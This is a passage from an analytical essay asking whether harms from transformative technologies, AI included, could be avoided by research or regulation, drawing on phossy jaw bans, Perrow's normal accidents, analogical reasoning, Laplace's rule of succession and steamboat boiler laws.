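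Governments that delayed a ban often feared foreign competition, which was also the argument in 1765. Devlin says Britain's main reason for delay was that a ban might hand the export trade to countries with no restrictions. Seven countries signed a treaty in Berne in 1906 to prohibit white phosphorus matches, and that October an MP asked the Home Secretary why Britain had declined to join them (Hansard, 1906). Parliament passed a ban in December 1908. Belgian manufacturers had said in 1895 that they wanted prohibition as soon as other countries would do the same. Competition can make a safer product too costly for one firm or country acting alone, and a common rule removes that obstacle, although Finland and Denmark acted without waiting for one.

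The French government had a particular reason to act because it owned the match industry, and having to compensate sick workers cut into its profits. It assigned experts to look for a substitute, and they found phosphorus sesquisulphide. France banned white phosphorus in 1897. American employers faced less pressure of this kind. Maryland passed the first state law to compensate injured workers regardless of fault in 1902, but the state's supreme court struck it down two years later, according to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*.

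One American company made and sold thousands of boxes of non-poisonous matches, at an extra cost its president put at less than 5 per cent. It gave them up because customers did not know about the danger and would not pay more. The disease disappeared from American match factories only after Congress imposed the tax and the Diamond Match Company let its competitors use its patent on the substitute. *Matchmakers' "phossy jaw" eradicated* (1996) credits both the tax and the substitute.

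The French chemists deserve some of the credit, but probably less than the laws. Their substitute made it possible to ban white phosphorus and keep the strike-anywhere match, which must have made bans easier to accept. But Finland and Denmark ended the disease more than twenty years before France adopted the substitute, and American manufacturers had the substitute for years without using it. The disease also persisted where the laws didn't apply. In 1925 Ward found that 14 people had contracted it, two of them fatally, at three American factories that used white phosphorus in fireworks, which the match tax did not cover.

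Phossy jaw was therefore avoidable, but it would not have gone away by itself. This supports the case for deliberate effort, though the most important effort here was legislation.

### Normal accidents

Phosphorus was an easy case in one respect, because a single substance caused the disease and people could stop using it. The best argument that the disorder was unavoidable concerns technologies with no such substance to remove.

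On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water failed at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room seemed to indicate that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped through the open valve. Other instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so the operators followed their training and reduced the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

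The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on the plant's organisation for the President's Commission that investigated the accident. In *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) called the accident "normal", by which he meant that such accidents are inevitable, not that they are frequent, in systems with two features he called interactive complexity and tight coupling. He extended the idea to other technologies in a book three years later.

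A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to contain it. A system can have one feature without the other. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow gives a dam as an example of tight coupling, because nobody can isolate a part that fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone else can take the class if a teacher is absent. A nuclear plant has both features, so small faults, which occur in any system, can combine in ways that confuse operators and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

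Perrow argued that safety devices can themselves cause accidents, because each one adds new parts and new interactions. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke off inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan and blocked the flow of coolant, and the core partly melted. Engineers had installed the zirconium as an extra safety feature. Princeton University Press' *Normal Accidents* notes that the Chernobyl meltdown happened during tests of a new safety system. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work explains why better management is difficult too. Operators must be free to act at once because events are unpredictable, but they also need central control because what they do affects everyone else, and organisations that are good at one tend to be bad at the other.

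Even if Perrow is right that accidents are inevitable, research might still make them much rarer. Suppose that a plant has the same chance p of a serious accident every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of at least one accident in n years is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For any p above zero, the chance of an accident approaches certainty as the years go by. If p is 1 per cent, the chance of an accident within a century is about 63 per cent; if p is 0.1 per cent, it is about 10 per cent. An accident is inevitable at both plants if they run for ever, but it is much less likely to happen within a person's lifetime at the second.

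Perrow's theory threatens premise 4 only if safety measures cannot lower p. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, attributes a similar claim to him, that the two features make a major accident more likely over time "regardless of steps taken to increase safety". Even so, people can decide not to build the system. Perrow himself wrote in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that if such a system could also cause a catastrophe, perhaps it should not exist. A funder who accepted the theory would pay for research into which systems have both features and how to do without those systems, and would spend little on more safety devices.

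### Organisations with few accidents

Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini, Karlene Roberts and others answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high-reliability organisations. They looked at two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They attributed these records to leaders who prioritised both safety and performance, training that let people act alone in a crisis, learning from near misses, and backups for both equipment and people. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. If the researchers are right, a well-run organisation can operate a complex and tightly coupled system safely.

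In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson reply that these researchers studied the wrong systems. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which nobody could say of an interactively complex system. It was not true of the Space Shuttle, which had more than 4,000 critical components. NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers that let the Shuttle fly with problems the agency had not fully resolved.

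Dulac and colleagues also object to Roberts's definition of a highly reliable organisation, which is one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Almost any dangerous organisation that is still operating would pass, since every second of its work is another chance to fail. They also point out that aircraft carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities. These objections seem right. Perrow's theory predicts good safety records in loosely coupled systems, so those records are not evidence against it.

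But Dulac and colleagues think Perrow is too pessimistic as well. His argument against safety measures assumes that engineers can make a system safer only through redundancy (backups that take over when something fails). They can also remove the hazard, replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design or separate its parts, and several of these measures make the system less complex. The bans on white phosphorus were measures of this kind. Engineers don't need to foresee every accident, either. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without knowing all the ways the ship might sink.

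They add that a system can fail even when every part works. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, its legs unfolded and produced a stray signal. The software engineers had been told that such a signal would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. The craft crashed, although the legs and the software had both worked as their designers intended. A backup copy of the software would have done the same thing, but an analysis of how the parts affected one another might have caught the problem.

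This is a good answer to the claim that safety measures cannot work, but it doesn't show how well they work. Dulac and colleagues offer examples rather than accident rates before and after engineers adopted their approach, and Leveson developed the method they favour. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but admit that engineers choose complex ones because these often do more and run more efficiently. Whether people can avoid an accident may therefore depend on how much performance they are willing to give up. The paper's writers accept that engineers cannot settle how much to give up, since the question is partly moral and political.

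Researchers have begun to apply both sides of this debate to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) follows Leveson in treating hazards as states of a whole system, which designers can eliminate or control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on Perrow, but warns that anyone who applies his theory to a particular use of AI must explain which interactions are dangerous. This requirement is sensible because the same model can be part of very different systems. A clerk who reads a model's draft letters before posting them has time to catch its mistakes, but the operators of an electricity grid may not have time if the model controls the grid and acts within seconds.

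## How can a comparison with a past technology be tested?

Premise 2 of the disorder argument holds that AI resembles past transformative technologies in the respects that matter. To test this, we have to work out which similarities and differences affect the outcome. Listing resemblances isn't enough, because anyone who dislikes the conclusion can respond with a list of differences.

### Hesse and Bartha

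In an argument from analogy, we infer that a case we want to know about, the target, shares a feature of a case we know about, the source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think the other planets had inhabitants.

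More resemblances strengthen such an argument only if they are relevant. Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "has the same length as", among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that lines of equal length do too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing such inferences, because relevance depends on the subject.

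In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed three requirements for a good analogical argument in science:

1. The source and the target share observable properties.
2. In the source, the shared properties are causally connected to the feature we want to carry over.
3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the properties and causes that are essential in the source.

For example, physicists once modelled the flow of heat on the flow of a fluid. A fluid is conserved as it flows, and this was central to the theory. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy failed Hesse's last requirement.

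Her causal requirement may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its smell. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. His guess was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction. But Franklin could test his guess with an experiment. Nobody can run an industrial revolution as an experiment, so a forecaster of AI needs a causal link more than Franklin did.

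Paul Bartha's 2010 account reduces the test to two conditions. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection in the past case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it. The connection determines which features are critical, and the rest can be ignored, however striking they are.

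Counting resemblances can mislead, as a comparison between Mars and Antarctica shows. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like Antarctica, but it was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Because cold hinders life, the comparison gives more support for life on ancient Mars than for life there today, even though ancient Mars resembles Antarctica less.

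An argument that passes these tests may still show only that its conclusion deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, as only morphine was known to do. He guessed that it might kill pain as well. The resemblance was a good reason to test the drug, but only the tests on animals and then people showed that it worked. Similarly, if the disorder argument shows only that a harm is plausible, that may justify some inexpensive research into whether the harm will occur. It doesn't establish how probable the harm is, which we need to know to decide how much to spend.

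### From weavers to translators

Suppose someone predicts that AI will ruin translators, just as the power loom ruined handloom weavers. Both groups are skilled workers facing a machine that does their work. To meet Bartha's first condition, we have to explain why the weavers lost their livelihoods.

A good explanation of why the power loom hurt weavers has three parts: the loom did the weaver's whole task, the trade was easy to learn and already overcrowded, and the factories offered few jobs to the weavers they displaced. Saying only that a machine replaced skilled work is too vague, because spinning machines did that too and at first made weavers richer.

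For translators, the answers are mixed. AI can do nearly all the work of translating a washing-machine manual, but the parties to a contract may still want a person to check the translation and answer for mistakes. The trade seems less likely to become crowded, because learning a language well takes years, but many more people could compete for the work if checking a machine's draft requires less skill than translating from scratch. Translators' chances of finding other jobs depend on the wider economy, and the history of telephone operators suggests that people already in the trade would fare worse than newcomers to the job market.

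We also have to look for a difference between the two cases that would change the outcome. Cheap yarn helped the weavers for as long as cloth still had to be woven by hand. If AI makes drafts so cheap that customers want far more text translated, and people still have to check it, translators could prosper like the weavers of 1790 rather than struggle like those of 1820, though their prosperity might not last either.

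The comparison therefore supports only the forecast that translators will probably lose income if AI comes to do the whole job, demand does not grow enough to compensate them, and they cannot easily move to other work. We cannot learn from the weavers' history whether AI will do the whole job. That history also concerns a single trade. To predict disorder across society, we would need reason to think that many occupations will meet these conditions at about the same time, which did not happen in industrial Britain.

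### Lists of likenesses and structured analogies

People who argue from history often stop at the first comparison that suits them. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials compared the site only with Milford Haven in Wales, which they considered the most similar. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) recounts that two researchers objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker Sea Empress ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

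The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May proposed in *Thinking in Time* (1986) that officials list how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before they draw a lesson from it. Neustadt and May had collected episodes in which American leaders chose poor analogies, or analysed them badly, and so misjudged what other governments would do. The lists do not show which similarities and differences matter, so officials still need to ask Bartha's questions, but having to list the differences makes them harder to ignore.

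Green and Armstrong found almost no evidence on whether forecasts from analogies are accurate, so they tested a procedure of their own. It has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and, if possible, lists the ways it could end.
2. The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible.
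4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and says which of the possible endings best matches how it turned out.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a fixed rule, such as taking the ending of the analogy with the highest rating.

The experts do not make the forecast themselves. Green and Armstrong suspected that experts have useful knowledge but are bad at combining it.

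The study used eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts that had already happened and offered three to six possible endings for every conflict. Experts who used their own judgement picked the right ending 32 per cent of the time, on average across the conflicts, compared with 28 per cent expected from guessing. Experts who used structured analogies were right 46 per cent of the time and did better than those using their own judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. On the researchers' one-sided test, chance would produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred.

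Forecasts were 38 per cent accurate when the expert could think of only one analogy and 56 per cent accurate when the expert thought of two or more. If the expert also had direct experience of the closest analogy, accuracy reached 60 per cent, though this figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Long experience in managing conflicts did not improve accuracy. In 22 cases experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. These predictions were right 25 per cent of the time, while the fixed rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

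Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, which is an important weakness of the study. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they wanted expertise, not a representative sample. But the analogies method took more work and fewer people agreed to use it, so those who did may have been more diligent or better informed. This is less worrying because experts who tried the method but could think of no analogy were right 34 per cent of the time, about as often as the rest of the unaided group. Still, with eight conflicts and no random assignment, the improvement of 14 percentage points is a rough estimate.

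Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues later tested analogies on two government schemes to promote technology in a European Union country, a subsidy of up to €400 for students' laptops and a course in internet safety for parents (*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, 2014). They asked 55 experts to predict outcomes such as the percentage of students who would buy a laptop. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, twenty used a simplified version of structured analogies, and the rest used group methods. The analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent on average. This smaller gain may reflect the simplification, because the experts made the final forecasts themselves, whereas Green and Armstrong had used a rule. The experts also recalled only about one analogy each.

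Simulations may be a better tool than analogies, even for the conflicts on which analogies did well. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that structured analogies were right 45 per cent of the time, and simulations, in which people played the roles of the parties, 62 per cent.

Conditions for forecasting AI are worse than in any of these tests. The most accurate forecasts came from people who could recall several similar cases and had lived through the closest one. Nobody alive experienced the Industrial Revolution, and there have been few transitions of that size. The experts also chose from a short list of possible outcomes, and nobody has a complete list of what AI might do. The studies give a good reason to use several analogies rather than one, and to follow a fixed rule rather than an impression, but they do not show that forecasts of AI made in this way would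 be accurate.

### How fragile a base rate is

A forecaster can also set aside the details of each case and count outcomes, which can work very well. Green and Armstrong retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was helping to design a school curriculum in Israel. His team members predicted it would take 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked an experienced member how similar projects had gone. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

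That forecast had an obvious reference class of many similar projects, but AI belongs to several classes at once. It is a general-purpose technology and may be a transformative one, and some people think it has more in common with the arrival of a new, cleverer species. Each class has a different base rate, or none at all, and we cannot choose between them by counting cases. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem.

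A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable an outcome is in the next case if it has occurred in k of the n cases so far. Suppose that the cases are comparable and independent, and that before seeing any of them we thought every value of the underlying chance p equally likely. We then weight each value of p by how well it explains the record, and take the average:

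∫ p · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. With no cases, the formula gives one half, and the record then moves the estimate up or down. The estimate never reaches 0 or 1, which is sensible when there are few cases.

In 2026 one advocate of the disorder argument used a list of five technologies: agriculture, writing, iron, fossil fuels, and electricity together with computing and telecommunications. If all five did harm at first, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.86 that the next one will. But small changes to the list change this probability greatly.

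| Cases counted | Harmful (k) | Total (n) | (k + 1)/(n + 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five, each harmful | 5 | 5 | 0.86 |
| The same five, with electricity harmless | 4 | 5 | 0.71 |
| The same, plus vaccines, sanitation and infection control as harmless cases | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The original five, with only agriculture harmful | 1 | 5 | 0.29 |

The definition of harm can affect the result as much as the list of technologies does. The lowest figure comes from a stricter definition, under which a technology must hurt most of the people it directly affects. Among the cases examined earlier, there is reasonable evidence of this only for agriculture. If badly hurting some people is enough, electricity counts as harmful like the others, because it displaced telephone operators.

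There are good reasons to distrust this list. The advocate, to their credit, disclosed that it came from a chatbot, which they had asked for the five largest technological transformations in history. When they followed up by asking about near-term effects, the chatbot left out the harms. They then asked whether there was a plausible case that each technology was bad for most of the people it first affected, and admitted that this was a leading question. A chatbot can make a plausible case for many claims, so these answers shouldn't count as five observations.

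The advocate treated vaccines, sanitation and infection control as exceptions because they do good directly. If that is correct, they belong in a different class from AI, but the forecast then depends on that explanation and not just on the number of cases. A forecaster who counts cases but leaves some out because they lack the cause of harm still has to show that there is such a cause and that AI has it, which is what Bartha's conditions require.

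Laplace's assumptions also fail. The cases are hardly comparable, since farming spread over thousands of years and a vaccine can spread within a decade. They are not independent either, because computers need electricity and steam engines needed iron. If the five technologies provide only as much evidence as two independent ones would, the estimated probability that the next technology causes harm, given that all the previous ones did, falls from 0.86 to 0.75.

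Even if the assumptions held, the uncertainty would be large. If five out of five cases were harmful, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that the underlying rate of harm was below 0.61. If four out of eight were harmful, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the rate was between about 0.25 and 0.75.

One approach is to try several reference classes and see what they have in common. Nearly every large change in how people work has badly hurt somebody, so most reference classes would support a forecast that AI will too. But that forecast leaves open whether AI will hurt thousands of people or billions, and whether research could help them.

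### Uses that need no close resemblance

Some scholars argue that analogies are useful even when they do not predict anything. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on nuclear technology, strategy or regulation. She excluded works that made no recommendations about AI or did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth.

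Hatz sorted the works into four problem areas. Some study the early years of a dangerous technology, such as the period when scientists knew that an atomic bomb was possible but nobody had built one. Others deal with security and strategy, including races between rival powers. One model she describes combines the logic of an arms race and a patent race. Surprisingly, it implies that investment in safety could increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A third group concerns international institutions and agreements, often the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The rest cover domestic safety regulation, such as requiring a plant's operator to show that certain risks are below a set limit.

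Hatz finds that authors use the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in three ways that do not require a close resemblance. Critics often object that AI is too different for the analogy to help, because it is software, private companies lead its development, and it has uses across the whole economy. Hatz accepts these differences, but authors still borrow concepts from nuclear history. For example, they adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if both would be destroyed, to rivalry over AI. They also draw warnings from what failed, and they find policy options to consider. A proposal for international control of AI sounds less outlandish to people who know that governments seriously discussed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

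She makes a good case that these uses are valuable, but none of them is enough to support a forecast. A concept can describe a stand-off between rival AI powers without showing that one will happen. An option is another proposal to consider, and it may or may not work.

Warnings are more complicated, because a warning that should change a decision includes a prediction. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study in the review, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals. That inference requires the two cases to be alike only in that rivals care about the lead and can refuse the plan. Hatz is right that AI need not be like a bomb in other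 ways, but we still have to show that the cause of the failure is present again.

The number of works is not evidence that the analogy predicts well. Hatz did not set out to check forecasts against outcomes, and she included only works that made recommendations, which probably left out some writers who thought nuclear history had nothing to teach. She also reports warnings from the historians she included that there was only one nuclear age and that nobody can observe how it would have gone under other policies.

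### An official comparison

Governments use historical cases as well. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of advanced AI models and asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argues that policymakers should not have to wait for observed harms, and that comparisons with past cases, modelling and simulation all count as evidence.

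Bommasani and colleagues examine three cases at length. The internet shows how early technical choices can persist after their risks become clear. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, which left consumers ill-informed and led to expensive lawsuits. Oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally, which Bommasani and colleagues take as a reason for outsiders to verify what an industry says about its own products. They also briefly cite pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts as examples of rules that worked. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the motives of tobacco or oil companies.

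In the long cases, people missed an early chance to prevent harm or concealed what they knew, and in the short ones, regulation succeeded. None of the six was included as an example of a false alarm or of an early rule that did more harm than good. The cases show that concealment happens and can be disastrous. To learn how often early intervention is worthwhile, we would also need cases in which officials acted on similar evidence and the danger turned out to be small.

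Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend disclosure, whistleblower protection and independent testing. These measures require only a more modest comparison, not a forecast of disaster, and that comparison meets Bartha's conditions reasonably well. Tobacco companies could mislead the public because they knew things that outsiders did not and stood to lose money if the truth came out. AI companies also have money at stake and hold test results that outsiders have not seen.

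One difference could weaken the comparison. Smokers were already dying, so independent researchers could have found the harm without the companies' help. Several of the harms people fear from AI have not happened yet, and AI companies may not know whether they will. If the companies do not know, requiring them to publish what they know helps less.

Bommasani and colleagues give an example of a prediction that did not depend on past cases: we don't need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it could cause extensive harm. Physicists knew this before the first test because they understood fission, and they could not have inferred it from the record of earlier weapons.

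## Did research stop steam boilers from exploding?

Premise 4 of the disorder argument is that research can reduce the harm a new technology does. American steamboats are a good test of this. Steam was a general-purpose technology, and exploding boilers killed thousands of passengers and crew. The federal government paid scientists to find out why the boilers exploded, and economists have since estimated how dangerous the boats were in each year from 1825 to 1860. The boats became much safer. The research may have contributed, but there is stronger evidence that a law Congress passed 16 years after the scientists first reported made them safer.

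### Why the boilers burst

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi), and he opposed higher pressures because he expected boilers to explode. The engineer Nancy Leveson tells this history in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). After Watt's patent expired in 1800, others built high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and economical. These became standard on steamboats on the Mississippi, the Ohio and the other western rivers, where fuel was plentiful but money and skilled engineers were scarce.

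A riverboat boiler was an iron cylinder partly filled with water. Hot gas from the fire passed through it in metal tubes called flues, and the surrounding water kept the flues from overheating. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) puts the depth of water above the flues at about an inch, compared with 14 inches in a locomotive. The engine drove the pump that topped up the water, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fire burning at each landing to save time, and if the water fell below the flues, the exposed iron overheated and weakened. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

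Crews also disabled safety valves to get more power, because an underpowered boat in a fast current could hit the rocks or another boat. The federal Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848.

### The Franklin Institute's experiments

On 24 February 1830, a boiler on the Helen McGregor blew up as the boat prepared to leave Memphis, and perhaps 60 people died. In May the House of Representatives asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, how to prevent such accidents. He hired two investigators, but steamboat owners and officers refused to help them and said the matter was none of the government's business, as Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts.

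The Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted the practical use of science, was already looking into explosions. The Institute had just finished an expensive study of water power, so its committee doubted it could pay for experiments and planned to send out questionnaires instead. Ingham read about the committee in a newspaper and offered money. Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist and great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, drew up a list of experiments that would cost about $1,500, and Ingham agreed. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research. Part of the grant's counterfactual effect is unusually clear, because the committee had already given up on experiments for lack of money.

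Bache's group built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a larger iron one, and fitted both with thermometers and gauges. Between 1831 and 1836 they tested several theories that engineers believed. One was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The group found that the water did not split. Another was that cold water entering a boiler full of very hot steam turned instantly into steam at enormous pressure. In the experiments, adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. Western boatmen thought only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The group took boilers to an abandoned quarry, raised the pressure gradually, and found that a slow rise was just as destructive.

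Crews checked the water level by opening taps at different heights, and the Institute found that a glass tube was more reliable. Mariners in the gCaptain forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* explain one reason. In a high-pressure boiler, water flashes into steam as it leaves the tap, so only an experienced operator can tell whether the tap is drawing water or steam. But glass tubes clouded up in steam until manufacturers developed a better glass around 1850. French law required boilers to have plugs of an alloy that melted when the boiler got too hot. Bache's group discovered that steam pressure could force some of the metals out of the alloy, which made the plugs less dependable. The chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

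The Institute sent its reports to the House in 1836 and 1837. It recommended regular inspections, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. The study ran in instalments in the Institute's own journal, but only 500 other copies were printed, and few people who worked on the rivers knew of it.

### Two laws and a second report

Congress showed little interest in the findings until April 1838, when the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) counts 81 dead, and Langlois and colleagues count 151. The House, which had been holding up a Senate steamboat bill, then agreed to a law.

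The 1838 law was weak. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, but the law did not say what inspectors should check. Inspectors usually just looked at the boiler, and most weaknesses could not be seen that way. They also depended on owners for their income, a $5 fee for each inspection. The law required courts to treat an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

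Ten years later, confusion about the causes of explosions was still common. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, studied the problem in 1848 and quoted the Institute's work at length in his report. The government issued the report in 1849 and printed 10,000 copies, so it probably reached many more people than the Institute's original had.

In 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law that set up a Steamboat Inspection Service. Its inspectors worked for the government instead of relying on fees from boat owners. They licensed engineers and pilots and could order changes to a boat at any time. Boats had to have enough water for their boilers and a safety valve in a locked case, so crews could not tamper with it.

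Inspectors also had to give each boiler a hydrostatic test every year, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. A weak boiler would leak or split but not explode as it would with steam, because water hardly expands when the pressure drops. The law also limited working pressure, to 110 psi according to Langlois and colleagues and 150 psi according to Bernhardt. Bernhardt adds that crews often ignored the limit and that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep pressures below 170 psi, so if the law made boats safer, the limit was probably not the main reason.

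### How much safer the boats became

Counting explosions does not show whether travel was getting safer, because traffic on the western rivers grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2.8 billion in 1860. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile. Langlois and colleagues therefore calculated explosions per million person-miles for each year and used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. Their main result was:

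ln R = −18.857 − 0.176T + 1.747 ln A + 4.129 ln C − 1.049L

R is the rate of explosions, T counts the years, A is the average age of the boats, and C measures how many people they carried. L is 1 from 1853 onwards, when the second law was in force, and 0 before. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the rate, each year multiplies the rate by e^(−0.176), or 0.84, a fall of about 16 per cent. The law multiplies it by e^(−1.049), or 0.35, a further fall of about 65 per cent. A similar variable for the law of 1838 was never statistically significant.

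Langlois and colleagues also used the years before the second law to project explosion rates without it. For 1853 they projected 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, but the actual rate was 0.0022. The gap then narrowed because they expected boats to keep improving even without the law. By 1860 the projected rate was 0.0037 and the actual rate was 0.0022. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives about 131 projected explosions from 1853 to 1860, compared with 47 actual ones.

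The paper is a first draft and contains some errors. Its mileage for 1830, the year of the Helen McGregor explosion, repeats the 1828 figures, which total 101.5 million person-miles. This is probably a copying error in one table. At that mileage, the explosion rate given for 1830 would mean 10.2 explosions, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number. The same rate gives exactly 15 explosions at about 149 million person-miles, a plausible figure between those for 1829 and 1831. A test of whether the relationships in the data changed after 1852 also contains a mistake. The printed numbers give about 3.9, not the reported 5.3, but both exceed the threshold of 2.7, so the conclusion stands.

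The estimate of 16 per cent a year is less secure. The unadjusted rate fell by only about 8 per cent a year between 1825–27 and 1849–51. The regression gives a higher figure mainly because it estimates a very large effect of crowding. It implies that if boats carried 10 per cent more people, explosions per person-mile would rise by almost half. That is hard to believe, because carrying more people on the same journey adds person-miles, which would by itself lower the rate. The estimated effect of crowding also varies greatly between versions of the model, and in one version it is slightly negative.

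Averaging the yearly rates over longer periods avoids these difficulties:

| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 0.043 | Helen McGregor in 1830; experiments begin in 1831 |
| 1833–38 | 0.023 | Institute's reports in 1836 and 1837; first law in 1838 |
| 1839–45 | 0.010 | |
| 1846–52 | 0.008 | Patent Office report in 1849; second law in 1852 |
| 1853–60 | 0.002 | |

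The rate on the boats fell by more than half after 1838 and by about 70 per cent after 1852, but changed little in the 14 years between. The figures for the first years are the least reliable, because each of those years had only a few explosions, except 1830, which had 15.

Explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, although traffic grew. This looks like an effect of the law, but some of the fall could be due to several improvements that boat owners were adopting at about the same time, including glass gauges and the "doctor" pump, which kept feeding water to the boilers when the boat stopped.

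The earlier fall is harder to explain. It came soon after both the Institute's reports and the first law, but few boatmen knew of the reports and the law was weak. Crews may have become more careful after the Moselle disaster. The standard western engine had also reached its mature form by the end of the 1830s, and builders had learned from years of experience. The turning point may also not be real, since such points are easy to find in a series of numbers after looking at it.

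### Research or regulation?

The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), credits regulation with solving the problem of boiler explosions. As Langlois and colleagues summarise his account, Americans trusted the self-interest of steamboat owners to protect the public, until the deaths forced the country to accept federal control. Langlois and colleagues call this "a kind of Whig history", meaning a story of steady progress towards enlightened government. They argue that boats were becoming safer long before regulation was effective, and suggest that the research the government conducted and published may have mattered more than its laws.

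Burke and his critics can both be right about the trend. The risk of dying in an explosion on a journey of a given length was about 80 per cent lower in 1852 than in 1825, but so many more people were travelling that deaths on the western rivers rose from 30 to 238. Congress had good reason to care about the rising death toll, even though a passenger choosing whether to take a boat would care about the risk per journey.

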